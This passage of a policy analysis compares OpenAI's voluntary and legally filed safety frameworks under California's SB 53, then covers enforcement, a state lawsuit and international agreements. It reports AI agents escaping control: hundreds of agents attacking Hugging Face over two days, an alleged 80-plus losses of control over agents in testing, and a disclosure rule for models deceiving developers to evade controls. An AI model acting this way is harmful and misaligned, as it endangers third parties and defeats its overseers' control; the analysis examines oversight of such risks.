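OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its plan under California law. It says the *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A critic could prove different things from each document.

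| | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for deployment | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels", with safety margins |
| Models with the most dangerous hacking abilities | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may approve further development if the residual risk is acceptable |
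| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | No such exception |
| Outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group may seek their views | OpenAI "may solicit" their views |

The row on hacking matters most. The top cybersecurity tier in the legal plan closely resembles the Critical level in the voluntary plan, and Astra reached the Critical level in 2026. But reaching the top tier has no automatic consequence under the legal plan, because OpenAI would first have to conclude that the remaining risk was unacceptable. OpenAI's firmest promise to stop is in the voluntary plan, which California may be least able to enforce.

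SB 53 requires a plan to describe how the company approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company needs to write little to meet this requirement. OpenAI's plan uses the phrase "may solicit" and lists what outside experts may do, so OpenAI could consult nobody about a particular model without contradicting that passage.

The legal plan is stronger in some ways. It has no competitor clause and applies to smaller disasters. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, since users may later draw out more.

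A court may not accept the division between the plans. SB 53 defines a safety plan as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the *Preparedness Framework* seems to fit that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary plan.

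The EU's Code requires measurable tiers for four named risks, including harmful manipulation, such as large campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI's published document defines three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory" and considers better suited to monitoring after release. The document is a summary of the plan OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may contain the missing tiers. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted text and can check whether it does.

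### What enforcement shows so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by failing to follow its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the case could become a precedent-setting test of the law. SB 53 did not allow the watchdog to take OpenAI to court.

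The two-day attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents in July exposed a different gap. Nobody was hurt, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack triggered no disclosure rule. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and to report other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. One remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

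OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training. That would close part of the gap but wouldn't by itself require companies to say how much risk they accept.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, relying mainly on laws other than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

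The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". This part of the case would be easier to prove if the policies were exact. A breach of SB 53 could also support the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

In the public nuisance claim, the state can argue that OpenAI endangered the public without showing that the company broke a promise, so a vague plan offers little protection. If the state wins, a court could also order particular safeguards, giving OpenAI a requirement it didn't write itself. The court hasn't ruled yet, so the case shows only that California is willing to bring such a claim.

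The suit also shows how hard it can be to check a company's conduct. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish but requires them to keep the redacted information for five years. That information could help the Attorney General prove a breach if the state can obtain it.

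### How California could change the incentive

SB 53 sets no limit, which its supporters can reasonably defend because a limit written now might be badly wrong and could be hard to remove. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The law relies on companies to design their own methods and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

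That approach works only if companies disclose something that the government can check. The Carnegie study treats the level of detail in safety plans as something California has yet to decide. The state could require each company to publish the most risk it would accept, how it estimates that risk, and what it will do if an estimate exceeds the limit. The state wouldn't have to choose the limit, but a company that didn't publish one would be in breach, so saying nothing would no longer be the safest option.

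Companies might respond by publishing very loose limits, but voters and lawmakers could at least compare them. The published limits would also be useful to other governments. Carnegie reports that Illinois, like New York, has already followed California's model. The UK committee that called for a definition of acceptable risk would have real examples to judge.

### An international agreement without a limit

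International agreements haven't filled the gap. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more demanding in one respect, because they required each company to set its own thresholds.
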